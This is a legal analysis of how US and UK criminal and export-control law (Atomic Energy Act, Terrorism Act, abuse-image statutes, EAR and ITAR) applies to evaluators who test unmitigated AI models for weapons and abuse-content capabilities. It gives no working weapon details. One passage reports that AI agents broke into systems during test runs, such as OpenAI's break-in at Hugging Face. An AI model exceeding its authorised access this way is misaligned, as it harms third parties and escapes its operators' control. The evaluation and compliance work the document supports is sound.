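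Liability under the Act still depends on the defendant's state of mind. Section 2274 of title 42 makes it a crime to communicate Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage, or with "reason to believe" that the data will be used in that way. Acquiring the data is a crime under section 2275 only if the person has that intent. A tester is therefore at greater risk when showing an answer to somebody else than when receiving it. Prosecutors have ten years to bring either charge.

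Section 2277 sets a stricter rule for current and former federal employees, contractors and their staff. They commit an offence if they knowingly pass Restricted Data to an unauthorised person and have reason to believe both that it is Restricted Data and that the person is unauthorised. The prosecutor need not prove any expected injury to the country. The maximum penalty is only a $12,500 fine, but the section covers contractors of any federal agency. It may well apply to a developer that sells its models to the government, or to an evaluator who used to work at a national laboratory.

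### Whether a model can produce Restricted Data

No court has decided whether a model's answer can be Restricted Data. Zhang and Henderson think it can, and that there is a "high chance" of liability even if the model worked entirely from public sources. They rely mainly on *United States v. Progressive* (1979). Howard Morland, a journalist, had interviewed scientists and officials and written a magazine article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The government conceded that the underlying science was public but argued that the danger lay in concepts that nobody had previously disclosed together. The judge temporarily blocked publication. The comparison is natural because language models are good at combining scattered public facts.

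As Zhang and Henderson read the case, the judge more or less assumed the magazine had "reason to believe" the article would injure the country, once the government had shown that it might. A prosecutor could make the same argument about a developer, especially one that had publicly warned of its models' nuclear risks.

They also distinguish between kinds of model. If anyone can download a model and extract nuclear secrets from it, its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) might themselves be Restricted Data. If the developer can filter the model's answers, perhaps only the answers would be Restricted Data. An unmitigated model behind an API fits neither case neatly, because the developer has switched off the filters but still controls the weights.

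The precedent is weaker than their conclusion suggests. *Progressive* was one trial judge's preliminary order, which doesn't bind other courts, and the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. The judge was deciding whether to delay an article, so the government didn't have to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt. The Constitution might also limit such a prosecution. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment probably protects text that people produce using a language model as a tool, and that classifying AI research would be a classic prior restraint (a ban on speech before publication).

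The Act's definition of Restricted Data doesn't depend on who or what wrote the information, so Zhang and Henderson are probably right that a correct and still-secret weapon design would qualify even if a model wrote it. It is much less clear who "communicates" the design when a tester types a question and a developer's server returns the answer. A prosecutor would also struggle to show that anyone had reason to expect vetted testers with a secure log to use the answer against the United States.

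Section 2274's wording on foreign nations is more troublesome because it refers to an advantage for "any" foreign nation, with no exception for allies. A developer that shared a correct weapon design with UK AISI would have to explain why this gave Britain no advantage.

Testers without security clearance cannot reliably tell whether a model has revealed a real secret or confidently stated something false. This helps them in court, since they may have no reason to believe that they hold Restricted Data, but it makes the results nearly impossible for them to score. Government specialists can score the results, and Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) describes Anthropic working with them in a top secret setting.

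### Information useful to terrorists in the UK

Team members in London face a law with no close American equivalent. Under section 58 of the *Terrorism Act 2000*, anyone who collects or records information "likely to be useful" to somebody planning or carrying out a terrorist attack, or who has a document that contains such information, commits a crime even without any terrorist purpose. A 2019 amendment, which Better Regulation reproduces, extended the offence to viewing such a document over the internet.

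English courts have narrowed the offence to material that gives practical help to a terrorist. This excludes ordinary things such as train timetables, but a detailed answer about making a toxin would still qualify. A tester who opens a log containing such an answer in London has therefore probably satisfied every element of the offence, whether the tester is British or American.

The defence of reasonable excuse protects testers. Under the *Terrorism Act 2000*, journalism and academic research now always count as reasonable excuses, and other purposes can also qualify. A university team would rely on the academic research example. A security firm or a non-profit might have to argue that its safety testing is academic research in substance, or that it is a reasonable excuse in its own right. Both arguments look strong for a contracted test with a written plan and a secure log, but weaker for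 a tester who copied the answers to a personal laptop and kept them after the project ended.

The defendant only has to produce some evidence of an excuse, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. The Director of Public Prosecutions must also consent to the charge. An honest tester in London is therefore unlikely to face trial, but relies on an excuse and on official judgment, whereas a colleague in San Francisco could say that no offence had occurred.

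Hall (2025), Britain's reviewer of terrorism law, sets out seven kinds of terrorist harm that generative AI might cause in *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* and assesses whether existing law is adequate for each. Computer Weekly reports Hall's observation that a suitable chatbot could spare an attacker the need to download instructional material. But anyone who saves the chatbot's answer still makes a record, so section 58 still applies to users, including testers. It doesn't apply to the model, because "only human beings can commit terrorism offences", as Hall wrote in a passage quoted in the Irish Examiner's *Terrorism legislation adviser says new laws are needed to combat AI chatbots*.

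### Child sexual abuse images

The law is a much more definite obstacle to testing whether a model will generate sexual images of children. Under section 2252A of the US criminal code, knowingly possessing such an image is a crime. The possessor must know what the image shows, but their reason for having it is irrelevant to guilt. The statute has no exception for research or safety testing. Its defence for someone who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police is too narrow to support a programme of tests.

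The federal definition of child pornography includes computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from those of a real child, as well as altered images of identifiable children. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects some wholly virtual material. Congress responded in 2003 with a defence for images made without any real child and a separate ban on obscene images of children, real or not. A tester cannot safely rely on that defence, because nobody knows in advance what a model will produce, whether the output will resemble an identifiable child, or how a court would treat a model whose training data included real abuse images.

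English law is hardly more permissive. A person who generates such an image "makes" it under the Protection of Children Act 1978, which covers realistic computer-made pictures. The legitimate-reason defence applies to possessing or distributing images, but not to making them. A separate exception covers making an image when necessary to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A tester might try to rely on it, but Parliament wrote it with investigators in mind. A new UK testing defence is meant to address this gap.

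Testers can observe whether a model refuses a request for an illegal image, but they can confirm that it would comply only by creating the image, and attempting to create one can also be a crime. The usual precautions do not help, because storing the image in a secure log is still possession, and sending it to the developer's engineers so that they can fix the model is distribution.

OpenAI's requests reflect the same difference between weapons testing and child-safety testing. In the submission that also asked for relief from export controls, Lehane asked the Justice Department for immunity for child-safety testing. For chemical, biological and nuclear tests, he asked only for export authorisations. Since OpenAI was already lobbying for legal relief, it had good reason to mention the weapons crimes if its lawyers thought they were an obstacle to testing.

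### How companies and accomplices become liable

A company can commit a crime only through the people who act for it. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) summarises the American and English rules. An American company is guilty of a crime that any employee commits within the scope of the job and for the company's benefit, whereas an English company is guilty if a senior manager commits the offence while acting within their authority. If a junior scientist at the non-profit knowingly sold the toxin answer to an attacker for his own profit, the non-profit would have a good defence in either country. It would have no good defence if its director approved the sale to raise money for the organisation. Senior people at small evaluators often run the tests themselves, so a crime by a tester is more likely to make the organisation liable.

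Both systems require a human with a guilty mind, which makes the law hard to apply when an AI agent does the damage. Slabe concludes that no criminal offence squarely fits OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, even though a person who had done the same thing would have committed several. That conclusion may be too hasty, because if somebody at OpenAI had known what the agents were doing and let them continue, a prosecutor could consider charging that person.

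Slabe wants legislatures to close the gap with a new offence modelled on the UK crime of failing to prevent fraud. Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system caused serious harm and that the accused company had developed and deployed it. Internal use would count as deployment. The company could avoid conviction by proving it had taken reasonable precautions. The offence would not cover an evaluator that had only used another company's model, but it might cover the model's developer. Slabe rejects strict criminal liability partly because it would convict careful laboratories along with negligent ones and deter useful work.

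Supplying the model could make a developer an accomplice, but only in limited circumstances. Under general federal law, a person who helps with a crime is as guilty as the one who commits it if the helper knew about the crime in advance and meant to assist it. If a developer gives a vetted non-profit access for a safety test and one of the testers secretly plans a poisoning, the developer is not his accomplice, because it meant to assist only the test. It could become one if it learned of the plan and deliberately kept his account open to help him. Under section 2339A, knowing how he will use the support is enough, even if the developer does not wish to help him.

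The developer of an image model is in a worse position. If it asks an outside firm to test whether an unmitigated version will generate abuse images, it knows what the firm will do and wants it done. Both could face the same charge, and a contract stating that the work is for safety would only confirm that the developer knew. In London, by contrast, a developer that asks testers for toxin answers is protected if the testers have a reasonable excuse, because there is then no crime to assist.

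Officials have so far relied on tools other than criminal law. After the summer's break-ins, Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI under consumer protection law, and fifteen states demanded records and tighter controls. Anthropic disclosed three earlier intrusions from its own test runs, and Meta made a similar disclosure. Slabe describes these events but mentions no prosecution of a developer or an evaluator, although an example would have helped the case Slabe was building for a new crime.

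## When a model's answer is export-controlled information

The export control rules, the EAR and the ITAR, classify a model's answer by what it contains. A tester's good purpose does not change the classification, although the weapons crimes mostly depend on what the tester knew or intended. When the State Department revised the ITAR's entry on biological weapons, two commenters asked it to consider the intent behind the research. *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2016) records that the department refused, partly to keep tests of intent out of its list. The London non-profit's toxin answer may therefore be controlled information even though everyone who reads it is trying to prevent poisonings.

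To classify an answer, a lawyer asks whether it concerns an item on a control list, then whether it contains the kind of information the rules cover, and finally whether that information is already public. Whether anyone needs a licence also depends on who receives the information.

### Listed toxins, pathogens and weapons

The EAR's Commerce Control List gives every entry a code. Human and animal pathogens and toxins are in entry 1C351, where the C stands for materials. BIS's *Implementation of Certain Australia Group Decisions* (2024) places ricin at 1C351.d.15 and saxitoxin at 1C351.d.16. Entry 1C353 covers genetic elements and genetically modified organisms, and 1C354 covers plant pathogens.

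These entries cover physical items. Information about those items falls under separate entries marked with the letter E, for technology. BIS (2023) lists 1E001 and 1E351 as the technology entries for pathogens and toxins. 1E001 covers development and production, and 1E351 covers disposal, according to a rule reproduced in Justia (2020).

The ITAR's list is the US Munitions List, and its Category XIV covers toxicological agents. Nerve agents such as sarin and blister agents such as sulfur mustard are on it as they stand. Biological agents are on it only if someone has made them more dangerous in one of two ways:

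- Genetic modification. This applies to twelve named agents, among them anthrax bacteria and the Ebola and smallpox viruses, if the change should help the agent survive in the open or defeat detection, immunity or treatment.
- Physical processing. This applies to any pathogen or toxin on the Commerce list, if certain kinds of processing should make it last longer, spread better or resist countermeasures.

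Ordinary anthrax bacteria stay under the EAR. A single conversation with a model can therefore cross from one agency's rules to the other's, for example if a tester first asks how to produce a toxin and then how to make it spread.

Answers about nuclear technology may come under a third agency, the Department of Energy. BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the EAR, leaves technology for producing special nuclear material to that department. A poison on neither list, however deadly, falls into a residual EAR class called EAR99, for which BIS seldom requires a licence.

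### What counts as controlled information

The EAR calls controlled information "technology", which BIS's *Part 772* defines as "information necessary for" the development, production or use of an item, along with a few related activities. It can take any form, including speech, formulae and computer files. Another rule, which the University of Washington's *General Technology Note* reproduces, limits the controls to technology that is "required" for a listed item. Technology is "required" if it is "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions".

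In BIS's example of the test, the list covers a product only if it runs at 400 MHz or faster. Methods A, B and C together get the product to 399 MHz. Adding methods D and E brings it to 400 MHz or faster, so only D and E are required and therefore controlled.

A toxin has no such threshold, because its identity alone puts it on the list. For entries of this kind, BIS counts anything peculiar to making the item, "regardless of significance". A step peculiar to making the toxin therefore meets the definition even if it is minor, but general advice on running a centrifuge should not, because laboratories use centrifuges for many other purposes.

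The definition only loosely matches how dangerous an answer is. In the EAR, "use" covers the operation, installation, maintenance and repair of equipment, and entry 1E001 applies only to development and production. Advice on poisoning somebody with a toxin the attacker already has may therefore fall outside that entry, although the criminal law on weapons instructions covers it. Development is a broad category. SLAC's *Export Controlled Technology*, guidance from a national laboratory, describes it as every stage before serial production, including design research, so a model's half-finished design can count.

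Asking the model about harmless substitutes reduces the export-control risk, because a harmless organism is not a listed item, but it may not eliminate that risk. Under the EAR, different products can share the same required technology, so if the model's advice about the substitute includes a step that is also peculiar to making a listed pathogen, BIS could still treat that step as controlled.

The ITAR's equivalent term is "technical data". *§ 120.33 Technical data*, in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, defines this to include information "required for the design, development, production, manufacture, assembly, operation, repair, testing, maintenance" or modification of a defence article. Because this covers operation, advice on using a weaponised agent can qualify. The definition excludes scientific principles commonly taught in schools and universities.

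Both definitions seem to assume that the information is correct. A false recipe is not necessary for producing anything, so a model's false answer is arguably not controlled. Testers cannot rely on this much, because they often cannot tell whether an answer works without trying it, and one correct, specific step in an otherwise useless answer may be enough for the controls to apply.

Much of what a test produces is not technology. For example, a report that the model outscored most virologists contains no instructions for making a virus if it leaves out the model's answers. Evaluators can therefore usually share scores and general conclusions much more freely than transcripts.

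### Information that is already public

Both sets of rules exclude public information, but the ITAR's exclusion is narrower. The comparison below uses BIS's rules and the copy of the ITAR in Lexaris, a legal database.

| Source of the information | EAR ("published") | ITAR ("public domain") |
|---|---|---|
| Bookshops, open libraries, open subscriptions | Excluded | Excluded |
| Website open to everyone | Excluded | Not among the listed channels |
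| Open conference | Excluded | Excluded if held in the United States |
| Research that the researchers are free to publish | Excluded | Excluded only at accredited US institutions of higher learning |
| Other public release | Excluded, with a few exceptions | Excluded if the relevant US agency approved it |

The research exclusion is a poor fit for confidential testing. The ITAR version covers only institutions of higher learning, so a non-profit or a security firm can't use it. The EAR version is open to any organisation, but only for results that the researchers intend to publish and are free to publish. A sponsor may review a paper before publication if it checks only that the paper doesn't reveal the sponsor's own confidential information. If a developer can veto publication for other reasons, the exclusion probably doesn't apply.

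Even without a veto, testers lose the exclusion for any answer they decide to withhold, because BIS treats research results as subject to the EAR once the researcher or institution chooses to restrict them. A dangerous unpublished answer kept in a secure log therefore stays within the EAR's definition of technology, even though posting it on an open website would generally take it outside that definition. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that confidential test results generally fall outside the exclusions under both regimes.

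### Answers written by a machine

Neither definition depends on who or what wrote the information. The Law Reform Institute, where two of Bloomfield's co-authors work, makes this point in Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*. A detailed drawing of a missile guidance system poses the same risk in a leaked document as in a chat window, and the rules treat both alike. The EAR also apply to all items in the United States, so they cover an answer that a model writes on a server in California.

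The Institute accepts that the agencies designed these rules for single transfers of fixed information between people who know each other, and that the rules poorly fit a model that produces unlimited answers on demand. That is a good reason to change the rules, but it doesn't exclude a model's answers from the current definitions.

Neither BIS nor DDTC had issued authoritative guidance on model outputs when the Institute wrote, and Bloomfield and colleagues were still asking for guidance on biosecurity tests in December 2025. As of August 2026, the definitions of "technology" and "technical data" contained no special rule for AI.

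### Whether models only repeat public data

Developers can object that models learn largely from public text and the rules exclude public information, so an answer assembled from public text should not be controlled. The Institute gives three replies, some stronger than others.

The best reply is that a model can produce something new, either by extrapolating beyond its sources or by combining scattered facts into structured guidance. The Institute quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who called such models "a reasoning engine, not a fact database". Current models can produce new technical information, but Altman's general remark doesn't show that a particular answer contains any. The reply is convincing when the model supplies a step that no publication contains.

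The argument that an answer is controlled is weaker when the model only collects published steps and puts them in order. Neither definition mentions compilations. A developer could argue that if each required step is public, nothing is left to control. An agency could answer that the selection and order of the steps are themselves necessary for production. The government argued something similar about the hydrogen bomb article in the *Progressive* case, but that case arose under the Atomic Energy Act, so it gives limited help here.

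The Institute also points out that the exclusions have formal conditions, which not all training data will meet. This matters little under the EAR, because posting information on an open website is enough. The conditions mostly rule out material that was never freely available, such as a company's confidential process notes. The point is stronger under the ITAR. If somebody leaks a weapons manual to an internet forum, anyone can read it, but the manual may still be technical data because no agency approved its release. Even so, some exporters read the ITAR more generously than its wording suggests. The University of Washington's *Public Domain (ITAR)* includes websites without access controls in its description of the exclusion. A university's reading doesn't bind DDTC, but an exporter that relied on it would be following a reputable institution.

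The remaining reply is that a private answer to one user is not publication. This is true, but it matters only when the answer contains something new, which the Institute has to show first. The exclusions cover public information however a person receives it. If a journal has printed a purification method, the method is still public when a model repeats it in a private chat. The reply does defeat the broader claim that anything a public chatbot will tell people is automatically public, but that claim could not apply to an unmitigated model, since the public cannot use it.

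The objection probably succeeds for a large share of answers about well-studied toxins, at least under the EAR. It is weakest for the most important tests, because those tests are meant to detect help beyond what an attacker could easily find. Relying on it also requires someone to search the literature for every specific step in the answer.

### Tests of models from four developers

The Institute also tested whether models produce controlled information in practice. It worked with an ITAR expert who had previously analysed for DDTC whether particular items were subject to the ITAR. The team asked publicly available frontier models from four leading American developers straightforward questions about several categories of the Munitions List, and did not try to get around the models' safeguards. Every model produced information that would likely qualify as technical data in at least one category.

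Just Security's account presents this as a proof of concept, not a measurement. The team did not build a way to check whether the answers were accurate, which matters scientifically, and also legally if incorrect information falls outside the definition. It also kept the categories secret to avoid showing people how to get round the ITAR. That is sensible, but outsiders cannot tell whether the tests included chemical or biological weapons.

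The account does not report how many questions the team asked, how often the answers qualified, or how the expert ruled out public sources. Without those figures, a model that gave one controlled answer in a thousand cannot be distinguished from one that gave hundreds. The tests are good evidence that ordinary models can produce technical data in response to ordinary questions, but little evidence of how often a biosecurity test produces it.

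### What removing the safeguards changes

Removing safeguards does not change the classification of a given text. If the public and unmitigated versions of a model produce the same paragraph about ricin, either both paragraphs are controlled or neither is.

The Institute's results also suggest that ordinary safeguards do not block all the information the export lists cover. Developers train models to refuse requests that could lead to serious harm, but the lists range from nerve agents to aircraft parts. A tester who uses only the public version of a model may therefore also receive controlled information, particularly on military engineering.

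Removing safeguards changes how often controlled answers appear and on which subjects. Refusals in biology and chemistry cover many of the same topics as entry 1C351 and Category XIV, so removing them exposes the answers most likely to be controlled. Testers then ask follow-up questions, which move the model's answers from general science towards specific steps. Their questions may also contain their own unpublished knowledge, which the model can repeat or build on.

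Testing has a practical advantage over public release because a developer can find out testers' nationalities before they use the model, which it cannot reliably do for anonymous chatbot users.

### Classifying the toxin answer

Suppose the toxin in the London non-profit's log is ricin. Different parts of the same answer could have a different status:

| Part of the answer | EAR | ITAR |
|---|---|---|
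| How ricin damages cells, at textbook level | Not controlled | Not controlled |
| A production method from an open journal | Not controlled, because it is published | Not controlled, because ordinary ricin is not a defence article |
| An unpublished step specific to producing ricin | Controlled under 1E001 | Not controlled, for the same reason |
| An unpublished way of processing ricin so that it spreads better | Left to the ITAR | Technical data under Category XIV |

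The EAR most likely control some of a detailed answer, and the ITAR none of it. The ITAR become relevant once the conversation turns from making the toxin to weaponising it. British law may also apply if the London team sends material abroad, and under it the exporter's state of mind can matter. Azman argues in *Owning the Code, Losing Control* that an AI system may need a UK licence because of what it can technically do, or because its exporter knows or merely suspects that its output could help a programme to build such weapons.

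Sorting a real log this way would be slow, because the Institute estimates that an expert typically needs hours to classify a piece of information. Both agencies will advise on request, though DDTC's advisory opinions do not bind it, and a procedure suited to one product would work poorly for thousands of answers. Software may eventually help. IAPS's *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification* reports promising preliminary results from language models that sorted items into export categories, but calls for tests with more realistic inputs. Checking whether a step is already public is a different and probably harder task.

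For a test lasting a week or two, the practical choice is to treat every detailed answer about making or modifying a listed agent as controlled and have an expert clear only the passages the team needs to share.

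## When showing an answer to a tester is an export

Suppose an expert has found two controlled passages in the London non-profit's ricin answer: an unpublished production step, which falls under the EAR, and an unpublished way of making the toxin spread better, which falls under the ITAR. Whether anyone needed a licence depends on who saw each passage, where they were and what citizenship they hold. Under the ITAR, it can also depend on any citizenship they used to hold.

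### Exports, deemed exports and releases

BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines an export to include any shipment or transmission out of the United States. Sending the ricin answer, with its production step, from the developer's server in California to a laptop in London is therefore ordinarily an export to the United Kingdom, even if the tester never reads it.

The definition of an export also covers releasing technology to a foreign person inside the United States. This is called a deemed export, and the rules treat it like sending the technology to that person's country. Showing an answer to the Canadian or the South African in San Francisco can therefore be an export, even though the answer never leaves California.

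A deemed export requires a release, which under the EAR happens when a foreign person inspects something that reveals the technology, or through "oral or written exchanges". Boston College's *Key Definitions* gives demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits as examples. Reading the production step aloud on a call or leaving it on a shared screen therefore releases it, just as emailing the file would.

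All four members of the team can open the log, but the word "reveals" suggests that a release happens only when a foreign person sees the passage. There was probably no release to a colleague who could open the log but never did. The non-profit can make that argument only if its system records who opened what.

Sending or storing unclassified technology is not an export under the EAR if the sender uses end-to-end encryption of a specified standard and does not deliberately store the data in certain restricted countries. The ITAR have a similar but stricter rule. The protection ends when a foreign person decrypts the log and reads it.

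### Whose nationality counts

According to the copy of the ITAR in Lexaris, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a lawful permanent resident nor a "protected individual", a category that includes US citizens, refugees and people granted asylum. The EAR define the term in essentially the same way. If the South African tester held a green card, the developer could show her both passages without a licence. Organisations founded abroad are also foreign persons, so the London non-profit is one regardless of its staff's nationalities.

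The regimes differ over people with more than one nationality. Under the EAR, only the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency matters, while the ITAR apply to every country where the person holds or has ever held citizenship, as well as any where they hold permanent residency. If the Canadian tester was born in Iran and gave up Iranian citizenship as a student, showing him the production step is an export to Canada under the EAR. Showing him the spreading method is an export to both Canada and Iran under the ITAR, and the State Department normally refuses licences for Iran.

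The State Department has proposed to drop former citizenships from the test because, in its experience, a former citizenship should not automatically make a disclosure an export to that country (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Defense export regulations to be amended*). Holland & Knight (2025) date the proposal to February 2022 and say the change was still planned in September 2025. A year later, the ITAR text still counted former citizenships. Crowell & Moring report further ITAR amendments on 18 September 2026, so an evaluator whose team includes dual nationals should check the current wording.

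### Four people and two regimes

Nationality matters so much under the EAR because of the Australia Group, a 43-member arrangement of mostly Western countries to prevent the spread of chemical and biological weapons. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, certain biological technology can go to member countries, which include Britain and Canada but not South Africa, without a licence. The ITAR's exemptions for Britain, Canada and Australia don't cover controlled information about biological agents.

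| Person | Production step (EAR) | Spreading method (ITAR) |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen in San Francisco | No export | No export |
| British citizen in London | Export to the UK; probably no licence needed | Export; State Department authorisation needed |
| Canadian in San Francisco on a temporary visa | Deemed export to Canada; probably no licence needed | Deemed export; authorisation needed |
| South African in San Francisco on a temporary visa | Deemed export to South Africa; BIS licence needed | Deemed export; authorisation needed |

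The "probably" is there because the licence-free treatment does not cover every agent. Ricin is also subject to the Chemical Weapons Convention, so the developer would have to check the exact entry.

The US citizen has fewer problems than her colleagues, but her employer is a foreign organisation, so she is exporting either passage if she describes it in a report to London. If she moved to the London office, the developer's transmission to her would also be an export to the UK, unless the encryption rule applied.

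Her South African colleague might find it easier to take part from London. BIS lets an organisation abroad that lawfully holds EAR technology share it with employees of other nationalities on certain conditions. For a South African, one way to qualify is for the employer to screen her for significant contacts with restricted countries, have her sign a non-disclosure agreement, and keep records that BIS can inspect. She must also be a permanent and regular employee, with either a job of at least a year or a long-term, full-time contract, so a specialist whom the non-profit hires for a fortnight would not qualify.

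This relief covers only deemed reexports, in which an organisation abroad releases American technology to a national of another country. If an answer goes straight from a server in California to the same woman in San Francisco, the developer has made a deemed export, so it could be unlawful for her to read there what she could lawfully read at the organisation abroad.

### Who the exporter is

It may be unclear who the exporter is, because the developer runs the server, the tester writes the prompt, and a colleague may forward the result. The EAR define the exporter as the person in the United States with authority to "determine and control the sending of items" abroad. The ITAR do not define the term but seem to assume something similar.

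The Law Reform Institute argues in Just Security that when a model produces controlled information, the exporter is the company that built the model, runs it and gave the user access. That company decides whether to filter answers, screen users or close an account. The Institute rules out a foreign user as the exporter because that person is the recipient.

The Institute was writing about public chatbots, and its argument is stronger for outside testing. The developer has chosen the evaluator, signed a contract with it and switched off the filters. It could also have asked for the team's nationalities before issuing any API keys. The EAR definition is about control over sending, and the developer could have stopped the sending at any time. That is the answer if the developer objects that it only provided access and the tester decided what was sent, as it might especially if it keeps no logs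 and never saw the question.

The Institute's argument that the foreign user is not liable is weaker. Any act that causes a release "to yourself or another person" requires BIS authorisation whenever an export to that person would. A South African tester whose prompt draws out the production step has arguably caused a release to herself. The EAR also prohibit causing or aiding another person's violation, so BIS could pursue the tester as well, even if only the developer counts as the exporter.

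For later disclosures, the best candidate for the exporter is whoever decided that a particular foreigner would see the text. If the non-profit puts the answer in a shared log, it is responsible for what its foreign staff read there. If a tester in San Francisco emails the log to a friend from Brazil, she has made the deemed export, and her employer may have to answer for it. A tester in London who sends it to Johannesburg makes a reexport, and American law still applies because the technology originated in the United States. If the evaluator reports back to a developer whose engineers include foreign nationals, the evaluator is releasing information to them.

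By the same reasoning, a developer would be responsible for the answers foreign customers get from its released model. Bloomfield and colleagues consider this an advantage of the export rules because it gives companies a reason to test their models before release.

### Models that the evaluator has fine-tuned

Evaluators sometimes train a model further before they test it, to find out what an attacker with good data could get from it. The evaluator and the developer then share control over the answer. Suppose the London non-profit uploads a thousand toxin questions and answers through the developer's fine-tuning service, and the new version gives a production step that the original could not. The non-profit shaped the answer, but the developer keeps the new weights on its servers and can still cut off access. On the Institute's argument, the developer remains the exporter. This is harsh if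 nobody at the developer looked at the training examples, though the developer agreed to the training and could have insisted on seeing them first.

The position changes if the developer hands over the weights and the non-profit runs the model itself. The Institute's argument covers only closed models that one company both develops and deploys, but here the developer and deployer are different organizations. The non-profit decides who can use the model, so it is the natural party to hold responsible for what its staff see. Whether the developer exported something by handing over the model is a separate question.

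It is also unclear whether the EAR would apply to an answer that a model wrote on a computer in London. Technology made abroad falls under the rules if it contains enough controlled American technology. For most countries the threshold is 25% of the foreign technology's market value, and there is no sensible way to calculate that share for a paragraph about ricin.

Fine-tuning can also create an export from the evaluator to the developer. If an American evaluator includes its own unpublished method in the training examples and a foreign engineer at the developer reads them, the evaluator has released the method before the model has answered anything.

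### Whether a safety test assists weapons design

The US-person rule applies even if nobody exports anything, so an all-American team working in one room still has to consider it. eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* bars US persons from supporting the design, development or production of chemical or biological weapons anywhere in the world without a licence from BIS. A similar ban covers support for nuclear explosives, except in a list of approved countries. Support includes any "contract, service, or employment you know may assist or benefit" the forbidden work.

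CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that this rule applies even to published or wholly foreign information, because it regulates a person's actions rather than the information itself. The exclusions for public information therefore don't protect testers from it. A person who is aware of a high probability that something is true, or will happen, counts as knowing it.

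This rule also defines "US person" more broadly, to include anyone physically in the United States. So the Canadian and the South African in San Francisco count as US persons when they help to elicit the ricin answer, even though they are foreign persons when they read it.

Bloomfield and colleagues ask whether an American breaks this rule by getting a model to describe how to modify a pathogen for a weapon. They think not, because testing a model in good faith to prevent misuse is fundamentally different from developing a weapon. The rule's wording partly supports them. It requires that there be weapons work for the tester to assist, and there is none if she only scores the answer and stores it securely. It also requires her to know that she may be helping such work, which is hard to say of someone who knows of no weapons programme.

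BIS could reply that the rule has no exception for good motives and that its "may assist" standard is easy to meet. It could add that a weapon can be designed without a laboratory, so a new weapon design exists once a model writes a complete one at a tester's request. This argument seems strained for a contained test, but it would be more plausible if the tester spent weeks correcting the model's mistakes or passed the result to a foreign government without asking what it was for.

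Bloomfield and colleagues are confident in their reading but want BIS to confirm it officially. A researcher who relies on it could go to prison if it is wrong, which may deter careful people from the work. Researchers can't realistically rely on getting a licence instead, because no licence exceptions apply to this part of the rule and BIS will refuse any application for an export that would make a "material contribution" to a weapon. An official statement that the rule doesn't cover genuine tests would therefore help evaluators more than a faster licensing process.

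The ITAR also control "defense services", which include helping a foreign person design, produce or use a military item. If the US citizen tells her British colleague why the model's spreading method would fail and how to fix it, she may be providing such a service, whichever country they are in. Her advice would go beyond the model's answer, so a licence covering only the answer might not cover the conversation.

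### Ways to comply

The easiest option is to choose testers who need no EAR licence, which in practice means US persons and nationals of Australia Group countries. This suits many biosecurity tests, since much of the expertise is in Western countries. It doesn't work when the best available specialist is from a country outside the group, such as Brazil or Singapore, and it does not cover ITAR information.

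License Exception GOV lets exporters send controlled technology to a foreign government agency or international organisation working with the United States or an allied government on counterproliferation or biodefence. The exception covers only that government's official use. UK AISI might qualify for some projects, but Britain already benefits from the Australia Group treatment, so the exception is most useful for agents that this treatment excludes and for governments outside the group. The London non-profit could not use it for its own research.

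A multi-year licence works for a stable team and a predictable subject, but the application has to specify the technology as well as the recipients. Evaluators test a model partly because they don't know what it will produce. A licence to share ricin production technology would not cover a conversation that moved on to modifying a virus, and the team might notice the change only after everyone had read the answer.

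Exporting ITAR information requires authorisation from DDTC in nearly every case. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense trade with UK and Australia liberalized* describes a rule requiring DDTC to decide applications for Britain, Australia and Canada within 30 to 45 days, where practicable, if no exemption applies. DDTC began expediting all British and Australian applications in September 2024, according to the Federal Register, the US government's official journal.

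Even this faster service is too slow for most tests. An evaluator who applied on the first day of GPT-5's three-week testing window would have received the licence between 9 and 24 days after the test ended, if DDTC met its target.

A team made up only of US persons avoids deemed exports but excludes many of the leading experts. Companies sometimes restrict such teams to US citizens, which is stricter than the export rules require. Permanent residents and refugees count as US persons too, and American employment law generally forbids employers to reject them for not being citizens. A team of US persons also works poorly for an evaluator based abroad, because sending the results to its head office is an export.

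Technology control plans, which universities and defence contractors already use, are a more flexible option. The Institute recommends them to AI companies whose foreign employees use unreleased models. A plan combines staff screening, training, access controls, logs of who used the model and regular audits. It keeps controlled information away from people who lack a licence and gives the organisation something to show an investigator, but it does not replace a licence.

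The person who prompts an unmitigated model sees the answer before anyone can classify it for export control. The developer may also have promised not to log the test, in which case the evaluator has to keep the records. One workable arrangement is for US persons to run the most hazardous prompts and remove controlled passages before sharing the results. Foreign specialists can still write the questions and interpret the scores. Information they give to US persons is not a deemed export, which requires a foreign recipient. However, they could not follow up on a suspicious answer in real time, which is often when a specialist is most useful.

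### Reporting back from London or the EU

The London tester also has to consider British law when sending information out of the UK. The Export Control Order 2008 and the dual-use rules the UK inherited from the EU restrict sending listed technology abroad, including by email. The British list uses the same codes as the American one, so it also covers technology for producing ricin. Sending an answer back to California is a transfer out of the UK, even though the answer came from there. Typing an unpublished method into a prompt that goes to an American server is also a transfer.

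British law exempts information in the public domain and basic scientific research. General licences allow many other dual-use transfers to the United States without an individual application, but they exclude some sensitive items. The non-profit would have to check whether they cover its agent, and if they don't, it would need an individual licence. The government aims to decide 70% of standard individual applications within 20 working days, which is again longer than most tests.

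British law has no general equivalent of the deemed export. A tester in London can usually show the log to a South African colleague at the next desk without a British licence, unless she has reason to think that someone will use it for a weapon of mass destruction. She still has to comply with the American rules on deemed reexports, and BIS says that obeying one country's export law does not excuse breaking another's.

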